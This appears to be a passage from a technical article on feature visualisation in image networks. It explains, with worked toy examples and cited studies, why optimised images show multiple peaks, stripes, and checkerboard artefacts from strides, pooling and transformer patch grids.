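In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised features inside Stable Diffusion, a network that generates pictures. They kept Adam's learning rate at 0.05 but optimised a compressed code for the image, and for only 100 steps. When they started from noise instead of a picture made by artificially strengthening the feature inside the generator, every test run collapsed into high-frequency noise. Reducing high frequencies in the gradient gave equal or better results in nearly every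 comparison. Gradient smoothing and a mild total-variation penalty helped with raw channels, but sparse-autoencoder features gave better results without them. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all these results by eye, on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features.

### Why one run reveals so little

Even a perfect run returns only one image and its activation, so it doesn't show whether other peaks exist, how high they are, or which inputs activate the unit moderately. Because the run keeps raising the activation, the image can also be very unlike anything the unit normally encounters. One feature in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's experiment reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. Bladon and Bent's best colour image for a face-selective brain region had a predicted response of 0.343, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face.

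The following example uses invented numbers to show how a run loses variety. A unit compares each image with two templates, $p$ and $q$, of lengths 1.0 and 0.9. The templates are orthogonal ($p \cdot q = 0$), so an image of one does not match the other at all. All images have length 1.

Suppose first that the unit outputs the larger of the two matches:

$$a(x) = \max(p \cdot x,\; q \cdot x)$$

An image of $p$ alone scores 1.0 and an image of $q$ alone scores 0.9. An equal mixture scores only 0.71, so there are two separate peaks. Each run climbs towards whichever template gives the larger match at the start and gives no information about the other.

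Starting from random noise, half the runs end at $p$ and half at $q$, because noise is equally likely to favour either. Several runs would therefore probably reveal both facets if the researcher displays all the results. Erhan and colleagues ran nine random starts for each unit but kept only the image with the highest activation as the unit's main picture. In this illustration, the main picture would be $p$ in 511 cases out of 512.

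Regularisers can make runs from different starts end at the same image. Let $q$ be the finest possible stripes and $p$ a broad pattern that barely changes when it moves by one pixel, and suppose jitter shifts the image by one pixel in half the steps. An image of $q$ alone scores 0.9 in the unshifted steps. In the shifted steps, its match with $q$ is −0.9 and its match with $p$ is 0, so the unit outputs 0. The average is 0.45, and adding $p$ raises it until only $p$ remains. Jitter has removed the peak at $q$, so all the runs now end at $p$.

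In experiments on real networks, optimisation also produces similar images from different starting points. For one hidden unit in an AlexNet-style network, Nguyen and colleagues started runs from images as different as a white photocopier and a truck, and both runs produced a yellow dog. Bladon and Bent ran five random starts for each of seven brain regions. The images for each region varied in shape but showed the same kind of content. For example, every image for the face region contained facial features.

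The images may agree because the unit has one dominant peak, or because the method tends to reach one of several. One dominant peak is plausible for the face region. But the photocopier and the truck came from groups of photographs that strongly activated the hidden unit, so the dog alone doesn't show everything that activates it.

Output units sometimes behave more like the two-peak unit. Nguyen and colleagues took pairs of training photographs that showed different facets of a class, made eight intermediate blends of each pair, and started a run from every image. The results usually showed one facet rather than a mixture. But runs that started from stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole ones. They suggest that whole peppers may have a larger basin of attraction because they are more common, or that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers.

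Now suppose instead that the unit adds its positive matches:

$$a(x) = \max(p \cdot x,\, 0) + \max(q \cdot x,\, 0)$$

Images of $p$ and $q$ alone still score 1.0 and 0.9, but neither is a peak, because adding some of the other template raises the activation. The only peak is a blend, $(p+q)/\lVert p+q \rVert$, which scores $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.35$. If no image in the dataset contains both templates, the dataset examples show them separately, while the optimised image combines them.

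Nguyen and colleagues found a hidden unit that may work this way. Its optimised images looked like a turtle wearing goggles, even when the runs started from averaged photographs of faces or cars. The 15 photographs that activated it most included turtles and scuba divers, but also whales and sharks. The unit might add evidence for several underwater things, or respond to a curved outline, roughly the shape of goggles, that many of the photographs share. The researchers tried two methods of highlighting the pixels responsible, but neither showed which explanation was right.

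## When do stripes and grids show what a neuron detects?

Many images optimised for neurons in a network's early layers show only stripes, curves or a mesh that fills the frame. The neuron may respond to repeating patterns, or to something small, such as a single edge, that the optimisation has copied across the whole image.

### Units in the first five layers

The images in *Feature Visualization* come from InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network also known as GoogLeNet. In *Sensory Optimization*, an article on neural networks and visual art, Evans (2019) describes the images for five of the network's early channels as curved diagonal lines, webbing, spots, grid squares and pink fabric.

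Many of the 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1 belong to families whose members respond to the same thing at different angles or in different colours. Most units in the first layer are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which look like small patches of stripes that fade outwards. A Gabor filter responds to edges and stripes of a certain width and angle, but only at certain positions. Most Gabor filters have a partner whose weights have the opposite signs, which responds where the first does not. Some second-layer units add the outputs of both partners, so they respond to an edge at one angle almost regardless of its position or which side is darker.

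In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond to single lines, and others respond to tiny curves, corners or textures such as hatching. Detectors for larger curves, small circles and triangles appear in the fourth layer, and detectors for spirals and object boundaries appear in the fifth.

These families do not describe every unit well. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers and tested the resulting features on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some features responded to curves at orientations that no single unit covered. One second-layer unit, which earlier researchers could not place in any family, combined brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and Gabor-like patterns. Stripes in an optimised image of that unit could therefore show only part of what activates it. Gorton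 presents these cases as examples and does not claim to have measured how common they are.

### Why a channel's image repeats

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that neurons in layer 3a, the fourth of the five layers, have small receptive fields. Images made with the channel objective, which adds up a channel's activations at every position, therefore show many of these fields tiled together.

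An example with eight pixels shows why the copies appear. Join the pixels end to end in a ring, so that there are no borders, and measure brightness from mid-grey, with positive numbers for lighter and negative numbers for darker. The filter is (1, 0, −1), and it moves one pixel at a time. At each position it subtracts the brightness of the pixel on the right from that of the pixel on the left:

$$r_i = x_{i-1} - x_{i+1}$$

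The neuron at position $i$ outputs $r_i$ if $r_i$ is positive and zero otherwise. For a fair comparison, every image has the same total contrast, meaning its squared brightness values add up to 8.

| Image | Highest activation | Sum of activations | Sum of all $r_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | 2.83 | 5.66 | 32 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 | 8 | 32 |

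The image in the top row is the filter, made brighter. It is the best possible image for one neuron and contains a single change from light to dark. The middle row has two copies of this pattern at lower contrast. Each copy activates its neuron less, by a factor of about 1.41, but twice as many neurons are active, so the sum of their activations rises by the same factor. Adding two more copies, each shifted by one pixel, produces the stripes in the bottom row, which give the highest possible sum.

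A single change from light to dark is enough to activate this filter, yet its channel image consists of stripes. Stripes would also result if the rule limited each pixel to values between −1 and 1 instead of fixing the total contrast, because every $r_i$ would then lie between −2 and 2, and the stripes already reach one of those limits at every position. Jitter doesn't remove the stripes either, because shifting the image around the ring moves the activations to other neurons without changing their sum.

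### Which stripes score highest

When a filter moves over stripes, its output also consists of stripes, with the same frequency but a different contrast. Call the factor by which the filter multiplies the contrast $\lvert W(k)\rvert$, where $k$ is the frequency, and call the magnitude of that frequency in the image $\lvert X(k)\rvert$. Components with different frequencies contribute separately to the sum of squares, so

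$$\sum_i r_i^2 \;\propto\; \sum_k \lvert W(k)\rvert^2\,\lvert X(k)\rvert^2$$

This score is the DeepDream objective applied to one channel, except that it also counts negative responses. Second-layer units compute something close to this when they add the outputs of a filter and its opposite-sign partner. One outputs the positive responses and the other the negative ones, so together they give the size of the response regardless of its sign.

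Fixing the total contrast fixes the sum of the $\lvert X(k)\rvert^2$. The score is then a weighted average of the $\lvert W(k)\rvert^2$, multiplied by the total contrast. An average can't be higher than its highest term, so the best image puts all its contrast into the frequency that the filter passes best. For the filter (1, 0, −1), the factors are:

| Cycles around the ring | Pixels per cycle | $\lvert W(k)\rvert^2$ | Score at total contrast 8 |
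|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain) | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The filter compares pixels that are two apart. Those pixels differ most in stripes with a four-pixel cycle, but are identical and cancel out in stripes with a two-pixel cycle. An image that divides its contrast equally between one and two cycles scores 24, compared with 32 for pure stripes with a four-pixel cycle.

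The formula contains no phases, so moving the stripes sideways makes no difference. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) proved this result for two-dimensional images in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They considered a unit that squares one filter's responses and sums them over all positions. If the image wraps around at its borders, the image of a fixed norm that activates the unit most is a single striped pattern at the filter's strongest frequency, in any phase. If the filter responds most to uniform brightness, that image is plain.

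The proof also covers filters with random weights. Saxe and colleagues drew random filters six pixels wide and calculated the best images for them, which were stripes, to help explain why untrained networks sometimes recognise objects surprisingly well. Stripes are therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned to detect them. They show the width and angle that the filter responds to most strongly, and even a random filter has such a width and angle.

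Trained filters tend to respond most strongly to stripes of intermediate width. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how strongly the first layer as a whole responds to different spatial frequencies. The response peaked at intermediate frequencies in several architectures and datasets. These response profiles had a correlation of 0.97 or higher between networks trained from different random starting weights.

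Chowers and Weiss tested whether first-layer units respond most to intermediate frequencies because these are the most useful for recognising objects. When they trained networks on randomly assigned labels, the profiles still had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from correct labels. Deep networks also performed almost as well when the first layer kept its random, untrained weights. Chowers and Weiss attribute the profile mainly to the statistics of small image patches and to the way gradient descent changes the weights. One would therefore expect medium-width stripes from a first-layer unit in almost any trained network, whatever its task.

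### Grids and checkerboards without strides

In two dimensions, each component has a horizontal and a vertical frequency, and some filters pass two different components equally well. One example is a filter with weights of 1 to the left and right of the centre, −1 above and below it, and 0 elsewhere. Turning it by 90 degrees only reverses its signs, and squaring removes that difference, so $\lvert W\rvert^2 = 16$ for both the finest vertical stripes and the finest horizontal stripes.

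Any mixture of the two also scores 16 per unit of contrast. An equal mixture is a plaid, a regular grid of light and dark pixels on grey. Different runs on the same filter could therefore end with stripes in either direction or with a grid. If the channel instead outputs only positive responses and adds them without squaring, the plaid scores only 71% as much as the stripes, because half its pixels produce no response.

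A centre-surround filter compares a point with its immediate neighbours, for example with a weight of −4 on the centre pixel and 1 on each of the four pixels beside it. On a checkerboard of light (1) and dark (−1) pixels, the response is −4 − 4 = −8 at each light pixel and 8 at each dark pixel, so the squared response is 64 everywhere. The finest vertical stripes give a squared response of 16, because the pixels above and below have the same brightness as the centre and cancel part of the response. Vertical stripes with a four-pixel cycle give an average squared response of 4.

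The checkerboard is therefore the best image for this channel, even though the filter moves one pixel at a time and the network has no pooling. Strides and pooling can also produce checkerboards, for a different reason, so the pattern alone doesn't identify its cause. The best image for a single centre-surround neuron is just one dark dot with a light pixel on each side.

### What the contrast rule contributes

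Putting all the contrast into one frequency is possible only because the rule limits the total and leaves the individual magnitudes free. Suppose instead that an eight-pixel image must spread its contrast roughly as photographs do, with squared magnitudes in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 for one to four cycles, and a total contrast of 8 as before. For the filter (1, 0, −1), the score is

$$8 \times \frac{2\times 1 + 4\times\tfrac14 + 2\times\tfrac19 + 0\times\tfrac1{16}}{1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{16}} \approx 18.1$$

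Every image with these magnitudes scores 18.1, whether its phases form a sharp outline or a haze, so the optimisation can't raise the score by changing the phases. The stripes therefore depend on the contrast rule as well as the filter, and some later methods change that rule by holding the magnitudes at natural values. The phases have no effect only when the score is the sum of squared responses. If a channel discards negative responses and doesn't square the rest, its total can depend on the phases.

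In this example, the broadest stripes contribute about 62% of the score and the four-pixel stripes only 31%, although the filter passes the four-pixel stripes twice as well. So the frequency in the optimised image is not necessarily the one that contributes most to a unit's response to photographs. Chowers and Weiss derive an extreme case for a simplified network trained indefinitely. The first layer's response to each frequency becomes inversely proportional to that frequency's strength in the training images, so all frequencies contribute equally when the network processes photographs. Real networks only partly approach this state.

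### Nonlinearity, borders and depth

The formula is exact for a single linear filter with squared responses and an image without borders. Most networks instead replace negative responses with zero and don't square the rest. If the filter's weights add up to zero, the responses on a ring also add up to zero, so the positive ones add up to half the sum of all the absolute values. Stripes at the best frequency, suitably positioned, then score at least 90% of the maximum, although another pattern may score slightly higher.

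The constant that a network adds to each response can matter more. Suppose the neurons on the eight-pixel ring output only the amount by which $r_i$ exceeds 2.5. The single copy of the filter now scores 1.5. The two copies score only 0.66 because repetition spreads the contrast too thinly, and the hard-edged stripes score zero because none of their responses exceeds 2.5. If every brightness value doubles, the two copies, which form soft stripes, again score higher than the single copy, by 6.3 to 5.5. Whether stripes appear can therefore depend on how much contrast the optimisation allows.

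Borders matter less when the filter is small relative to the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, the centre-surround filter fits at 222 × 222 positions without wrapping around. At this size, a checkerboard scores 62.9, and no image can exceed 64. Saxe and colleagues proved more generally that, for a given filter, the most that stripes can lose near the borders shrinks in inverse proportion to the image's width.

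A layer's depth changes the result most. A unit in a later layer combines many filters with nonlinear steps between them, so a single frequency need not activate it most, and the repeated motif can be a web or a curve. Repeating the motif can still raise the channel's total activation, but the copies may overlap and hide what one neuron responds to.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, found such a case in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. Optimising an image for one neuron gave a circular pattern in the upper right of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the lower left. They then optimised a larger image to activate the unit at all positions, much as the channel objective does. The result looked like a field of slanted edges, without the circular pattern.

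Another unit in VGG-19 responds to a dark grid on a lighter background. The grid's position and rotation make little difference, but its spacing and dark colour matter. The repetition is part of what this unit detects, because even an image optimised for a single neuron contains the grid.

Comparing the neuron and channel objectives is therefore a useful check. If stripes or a grid fill the receptive field when one neuron is the target, the unit responds to repetition within that field. If the neuron's image contains only one edge or dot, the repetition in the channel image probably comes from the channel objective. *Feature Visualization* recommends using the neuron objective from layer 4c onwards because the patterns there are more complex, but Cadena and colleagues' example comes from much earlier in a network. The check is limited because a Gabor filter contains a few stripes, so its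 neuron image will too, even if a single edge also activates it strongly.

### The same preference in photographs

Photographs go through the same filters as optimised images, so a photograph with high contrast at the right spacing and angle will strongly activate a stripe-selective unit, whatever object carries the pattern. Woven fabric, window blinds and fences all repeat light and dark at regular intervals, so they should appear together in the unit's dataset examples. *Feature Visualization* labels one channel in layer 4a "Bookshelves", and a row of book spines also forms vertical stripes.

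If a neuron's dataset examples show fences, it might respond to fences or only to their spacing in pixels, which halves when the photographer stands twice as far away. If the spacing varies widely across the crops, tuning to one spacing is a poor explanation. If other examples show blinds and shirts with the same spacing as the fences, the neuron is more likely to be responding to the spacing.

It also matters here whether images are ranked by their maximum or mean activation. On the eight-pixel ring, an image with four light pixels followed by four dark ones has a maximum activation of 2, the same as the hard-edged stripes, but its activations add up to only 4, while those of the stripes add up to 8. Ranking by the maximum would therefore tie plain edges with stripes, and ranking by the mean would put the stripes first. If the optimised image has stripes but the top crops contain isolated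 edges, the unit is probably an edge detector.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in the fourth layer of InceptionV1 whose optimised images have a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The dataset examples for one of these units are crops around its strongest activation in each photograph. They include the latticework of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick.

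The common factor in the crops is a change in spatial frequency, which matches the optimised image. Many of the crops show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background. These crops alone could suggest that the unit detects the edges of objects, but it also activates for the text of a watermark and for the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

The researchers then tested this explanation with artificial images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the arrangement and varied the ratio between the patterns' frequencies. Each unit responded only within a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

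The connections into these units form two groups, one from third-layer units that respond to fine textures and one from units that respond to coarse ones. Optimising an image for each group as a whole gave a generic fine texture and a generic coarse one. To test whether the groups responded to frequency in general or only to those particular textures, the researchers showed them cosine patterns of many frequencies and angles. The responses depended on frequency and hardly at all on angle, so the fine and coarse patterns in the optimised images reflected what the groups detect.

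Even then, not every detail of the optimised images reflected that preference. The side with fine texture was always green and magenta, although the photographs that activated the units were not limited to those colours. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* suggests that bright greens and magentas slightly activate the group that responds to fine textures, so the optimisation can raise the activation a little by adding them.

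## When are grids and checkerboards artefacts of the method?

A grid in an optimised image can show what a channel responds to, since some filters respond most strongly to a checkerboard even when they move one pixel at a time. A grid can also come from downsampling, in which a network shrinks its arrays of activations by moving a filter or pooling window two or more cells at a time. Downsampling can put a grid into the optimised image of a unit that doesn't respond to grids in photographs. Such a grid is an artefact because its spacing and position come from how the network samples the image, not from anything the unit learned to detect.

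### How a stride writes a grid into the gradient

A small example comes from Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), who studied noise in gradients. Take a 16 × 16 image in which every pixel is 1, and the filter

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a stride of 2, the filter has 8 × 8 = 64 positions that don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. If the objective is the sum of all 64 outputs, the gradient at each pixel is that weight. The gradient therefore repeats the filter across the image. It is 1 at 192 pixels and −1 at the other 64, one in every block of four. A step of gradient ascent lightens three pixels in each block and darkens the fourth.

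With a stride of 1, each pixel away from the borders is multiplied by all four weights, so its gradient is their sum, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The gradient is the same at all these pixels, so a step only makes the image brighter.

The next table compares a plain image with the repeated filter. Both use only pixel values of 1 and −1 so that they have the same norm. The last column averages over the four ways the image can line up with the windows.

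| Image | Average output when the grid lines up with the windows | Average output over all four alignments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, every pixel 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The filter repeated as a grid | 4 | 1 |

When the grid lines up, it scores 4, twice as much as the plain image. Moving it by one pixel in any direction reduces its score to 0. The gradient is correct, because this channel does respond strongly to the aligned grid, but the response depends on an exact alignment that is rare in photographs. A filter with a stride of 1 covers all four alignments and gives the plain image a higher score. Jitter has the same effect by moving the image instead of the filter.

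In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) compared two ways of running DeepDream. Keeping the image in a fixed position produced severe artefacts, which were weaker when they applied the network at a different position in each step. This is direct evidence about optimised images, although they judged the artefacts by eye.

### Uneven coverage

To calculate the gradient of a convolutional layer, the computer multiplies each output's gradient by the layer's weights and adds the results to the pixels under that output's window. Odena and colleagues point out that many image generators use the same operation, called deconvolution or transposed convolution, to enlarge small grids into pictures. Those generators were already known for producing checkerboards.

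The problem is worst when the stride doesn't divide the width of the filter. Along one row, a filter 3 pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers pixels alternately once and twice. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others only one. The first layer of AlexNet, with its 11-pixel filters and stride of 4, covers each pixel between four and nine times, in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels.

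Even coverage doesn't guarantee a flat gradient, as the 2 × 2 filter shows. If every output counts equally, the gradient is flat only when the weights that land on each type of pixel add up to the same total. A network could in principle learn such weights, but Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, argue that training can't be expected to meet such an exact condition. They place a fixed averaging filter, as wide as the stride, before each strided convolution. In the example above, any 2 × 2 window of the gradient contains three 1s and one −1, so averaging gives 0.5 everywhere and the grid disappears.

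Kinoshita and Kiya confirmed this for the gradient of one layer in a small network. They also trained four networks with and without the extra fixed layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The layer raised accuracy on test images in all four, including from 81.2% to 86.2% in an 18-layer ResNet. It changes both the gradient and what the network learns, so the gain doesn't show that the checkerboard alone was lowering accuracy. They did not optimise images for individual units.

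A filter one pixel wide with a stride of 2 is an extreme case. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) note in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that it uses only one position in four, so the other three get no gradient through it. The two ResNets in their experiments have such filters on shortcut paths, alongside wider filters that do reach the skipped positions. Those positions therefore still get some gradient, but the combined gradient is uneven.

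Grids from successive layers can combine. Later strided layers leave coarser patterns than early ones because each cell they work on stands for several pixels. The spacing of a layer's pattern in pixels is the product of the strides up to and including that layer. A ResNet-50 halves its grid five times, so the possible spacings are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and a regular grid with any other spacing needs a different explanation.

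### Max-pooling and the spectrum of the gradient

In max-pooling, only the cell with the largest value in each window affects the output. If a gradient of 1 reaches a 2 × 2 window, that cell gets all of it and the other three get zero, whereas average-pooling would give each cell 0.25. The position of the largest value depends on the image, so max-pooling should produce irregular speckle rather than a regular grid. Odena and colleagues saw both patterns in DeepDream images and attributed the less organised one to max-pooling.

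Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these effects in saliency maps. A saliency map is a heatmap for one photograph, and the simplest kind shows the gradient of a class score at each pixel. They followed this gradient backwards through a ResNet-50, calculated its Fourier components at each layer, and averaged the components' magnitudes over all angles. They then fitted a straight line to magnitude against frequency. A steep downward slope means the gradient contains little fine detail, and a slope near zero means it contains a lot.

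The proportion of fine detail jumped at each downsampling step and stayed roughly constant in between. An untrained ResNet-50 gave a similar curve, so training isn't needed for the effect. In a version with average-pooling, the gradient contained much less fine detail, and the visible checkerboard became fainter.

Muzellec and colleagues conclude that max-pooling is a primary source of the high frequencies. Their ResNet-50 comparison can't isolate the effect of max-pooling because, according to their appendix, the average-pooling version also replaced the strided convolutions. Their VGG16 results are better evidence, since that network shrinks its grids only by max-pooling. In VGG16, gradients gained high frequencies at the max-pooling steps, while average-pooling removed high frequencies. Reducing the max-pooling stride from 2 to 1 also reduced the high frequencies, but raising it to 4 made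 no clear difference. Keeping only the largest value in each window and skipping positions therefore both seem to contribute to the high frequencies.

The researchers tested whether the fine detail carried information by removing it and measuring how well the gradient still predicted the effect of small changes to the image. The error hardly grew. They also scored each map by adding and removing pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracking the class probability. Filtering out the fine detail improved the scores of many maps, raising the plain gradient map's score from 0.18 to 0.28. Two methods that average many squared or varying gradients scored about the same with and without the filter.

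These experiments show that downsampling adds high frequencies to the gradients behind saliency maps, and that much of this fine detail can be removed without harming the maps. They only suggest the same for optimised images. Activation maximisation adds up thousands of gradients, each from a slightly different image, so speckle that changes from step to step may largely cancel out while a fixed lattice accumulates. Regularisers and Adam then alter the total. The spectrum of one gradient is therefore not enough to predict how much of the pattern remains in the final image.

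### Evidence from optimised images

The 2023 paper by Herdt and colleagues comes closer. They recorded a photograph's activations partway through an untrained ResNet-34, then optimised a new image from noise to reproduce them, without regularisers. They repeated this with a version of the network that shrinks its activation grids by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells instead of skipping them. They attribute the noise in the ordinary network's image to its strided convolutions. Neither network was trained, so learned preferences can't explain the difference. But this is a single pair of images, optimised to match a set of activations rather than to maximise one unit.

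They also tested whether noise that produces the intended activations in one network does so in another. For 500 photographs of wild animals, they optimised images to match the activations of a trained ResNet-50. They then ran these images through two other networks and compared the activations with those for the original photographs. The table shows the average similarity for images optimised to match activations from the second of the ResNet-50's four groups of layers, where a value of 1 would mean the same pattern of activations.

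| Optimisation | Similarity in a ResNet-34 | Similarity in a VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.931 | 0.670 |
| Fourier coordinates and one-pixel jitter | 0.905 | 0.711 |

The unregularised images score higher than the regularised ones on the ResNet-34, which downsamples in much the same way as the ResNet-50. The order reverses on the VGG-19, which uses max-pooling. Herdt and colleagues generally found relatively higher scores when both networks used strided convolutions. Some of the detail in an unregularised image therefore probably fits the sampling grid that the two ResNets share. The ResNets also share other features, so the strides may not explain the whole difference.

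### Patch grids in vision transformers

A vision transformer also samples the image on a grid. Cutting an image into patches 16 pixels wide and multiplying each by the same matrix is equivalent to applying filters of that width with a stride of 16. Each pixel belongs to one patch, and its gradient depends on the weights for its position in that patch. If every patch received the same gradient, the pixel gradient would repeat every 16 pixels, possibly with jumps at patch edges. But position information and self-attention make the gradients differ between patches, so any repetition should be imperfect.

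Several recent papers show that the patch grid affects what a transformer computes. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) shifted images against the grid by half a patch horizontally, vertically or both, mapped the outputs back to the original pixels, and averaged them with the unshifted output. The average was slightly more accurate than a single pass at labelling the regions of a scene, estimating depth and matching points between images. On street scenes, four shifts chosen to fit the patch size scored 53.53 for region labels, compared with 53.22 for four general shifts and 52.90 for a single pass. The outputs therefore depend slightly on where the patch edges fall.

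*Can't Find Waldo* (2026) points out that moving the grid by a few pixels changes which details are split between two patches. *ElasticDino* (2026) looked for patterns that come from the network rather than the picture by examining nearly uniform areas of photographs. Edges in different channels coincided more often in these areas than across whole images, even though uniform areas contain hardly any edges.

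None of this shows that optimised images contain a visible patch grid. The main evidence on such images comes from *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), which visualised 38 models. For neurons in the small two-layer networks inside each block, the paper reports edges and textures in early blocks and recognisable objects in later ones. It doesn't report a grid at patch spacing.

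They still needed several remedies. They penalised total variation, jittered the image by up to 32 pixels, and randomly shifted and scaled its colours. They also added random noise to the pixels, reducing it to zero over the 400 steps. They call this "Gaussian smoothing", but it doesn't blur the image. It favours patterns that still activate the neuron when the pixels are noisy. At each step they optimised eight altered copies together. Since 32 pixels is twice the patch width, the jitter covers every possible alignment with the grid. It would therefore suppress a patch grid in the gradient, so clean pictures don't show that the gradient has no grid.

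The same procedure failed for keys, queries and values, the numbers that self-attention uses to determine how patches influence each other. High-frequency patterns dominated those images. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this is because the network packs too many concepts into the 768 numbers in each of these layers, compared with 3,072 in the two-layer networks. Max-pooling can't be the cause, because the standard vision transformer doesn't use it.

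Blocks can also appear in the heatmaps that researchers print beside dataset examples. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traces one such pattern to the final step of making the heatmap, which enlarges a 7 × 7 grid by a factor of 32 to fit the image. One of the affected transformers, Swin, processes the image in shifting windows. These are unlikely to be the cause, because two networks without them had the same blocks or stronger ones.

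### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. It is usually made by following the gradient of a class score, which is also how activation maximisation works. *Feature Visualization* links adversarial examples to the fine patterns that fill images optimised without regularisers. With enough optimisation steps, some of what the unit really detects also appears, but the fine patterns still dominate.

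The 2 × 2 filter shows how a stride could contribute. Changing each pixel of the plain image by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient raises the sum of the outputs by 2.56, compared with only 1.28 for brightening every pixel by 0.01. The change that follows the gradient adds a faint grid at the finest possible spacing, which is hard to see.

Odena and colleagues suggest that concentrating the gradient on a few pixels may make adversarial examples worse, but they did not investigate this. A simple calculation supports the idea only in part. Suppose one pixel in four has a gradient of 1 and the rest have zero, instead of 0.25 everywhere. A change to the image with a fixed Euclidean norm can then have twice the effect, because all of it can go into the pixels with a nonzero gradient. If the change to each pixel is limited separately, the greatest possible effect is the same in both cases.

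Adversarial training adds such altered images to training so that small changes affect the output less. This should make the gradient less noisy, so optimised images should need less regularisation. Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues found support for this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), where they generated recognisable pictures by following the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier.

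Recognisable pictures can still contain a grid, because adversarial training leaves the strides in place. Herdt and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the checkerboard from hidden-layer gradients in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from that work. They averaged each gradient over four one-pixel shifts at every strided convolution after the first. This reduced the gradients' total variation by 18.7%, compared with 13.2% in an ordinary ResNet-50, so the adversarially trained network still had the grid, and it may have made up a larger share of the variation there. A fair test for optimised images would use the same units, starting noise and regularisers in two networks that differ only in adversarial training.

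The cause of the high-frequency patterns is only partly understood. *Feature Visualization* said this in 2017, while naming strides and pooling as an important part of the cause. The later experiments add evidence for the role of strides and pooling, but they don't explain the noise in a transformer's keys and queries, or how much of the fine detail in an image reflects non-robust features that the network learned because they help it classify photographs.

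### Separating an artefact from a preference

One way to test for an artefact is to shift a finished image one pixel at a time and record the channel's total activation at each position. If the pattern is locked to the sampling grid, the total falls and recovers at intervals that match a product of the strides. With the 2 × 2 filter, for example, it goes from 4 to 0 and back to 4 after two pixels. If the pattern is a texture that the channel detects anywhere, the total should stay almost level. The total is a better measure than a single neuron's activation, because a neuron tuned to real stripes also responds less when they move by half a cycle. A transformer with 16-pixel patches has 16 × 16 = 256 alignments to try, and Ercan's four half-patch shifts are a quick first check.

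One way to test whether downsampling causes a grid is to run the same optimisation with average-pooling in place of max-pooling, or with positions blended instead of skipped. If the grid disappears and the rest of the picture stays, downsampling probably caused it. But the swap may create a different network. When Herdt and colleagues averaged over shifts in the forward calculation of a ResNet-34, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 53.3%. Altering only the backward calculation avoided this, because it removes the grid from the gradient but leaves every activation unchanged. If an image made this way activates the unit in the original network about as strongly as the image with the grid did, the grid wasn't necessary to activate the unit.

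An untrained network with the same layers is another useful comparison. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that a single convolutional layer with random weights can lead some saliency methods to produce what looks like the output of an edge detector. If an untrained network gives the same grid, training didn't create it, although the trained unit may still respond to it.

Repeating the optimisation from different starting noise can help show whether a grid is an artefact. Without jitter, a grid that comes from the strides should appear in the same place in every run. Stripes that a channel detects at any position should appear in a different place each time, because their phase doesn't affect the score. Averaging the finished images from 16 runs leaves the grid at full contrast but reduces stripes with random phases to about a quarter of their original contrast. Image borders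 can also hold a pattern in place, so it is better to compare the centres of the images.

**Measuring the response to gratings.** A synthetic grating contains one frequency at a known angle, phase and contrast. Suppose a channel has a stride of 4, like the first layer of AlexNet, and replaces negative responses with zero. In an image 224 pixels wide, stripes with 56 cycles repeat every 4 pixels, so the filter lands on the same part of the cycle at every position. Stripes with 54 cycles look almost identical, but the part of the cycle under the filter changes from one position to the next. The table shows the channel's average output as a share of the highest response of one neuron, assuming that the filter passes both frequencies equally well and that the image wraps around.

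| Cycles across the image | Worst phase | Best phase | Average over phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

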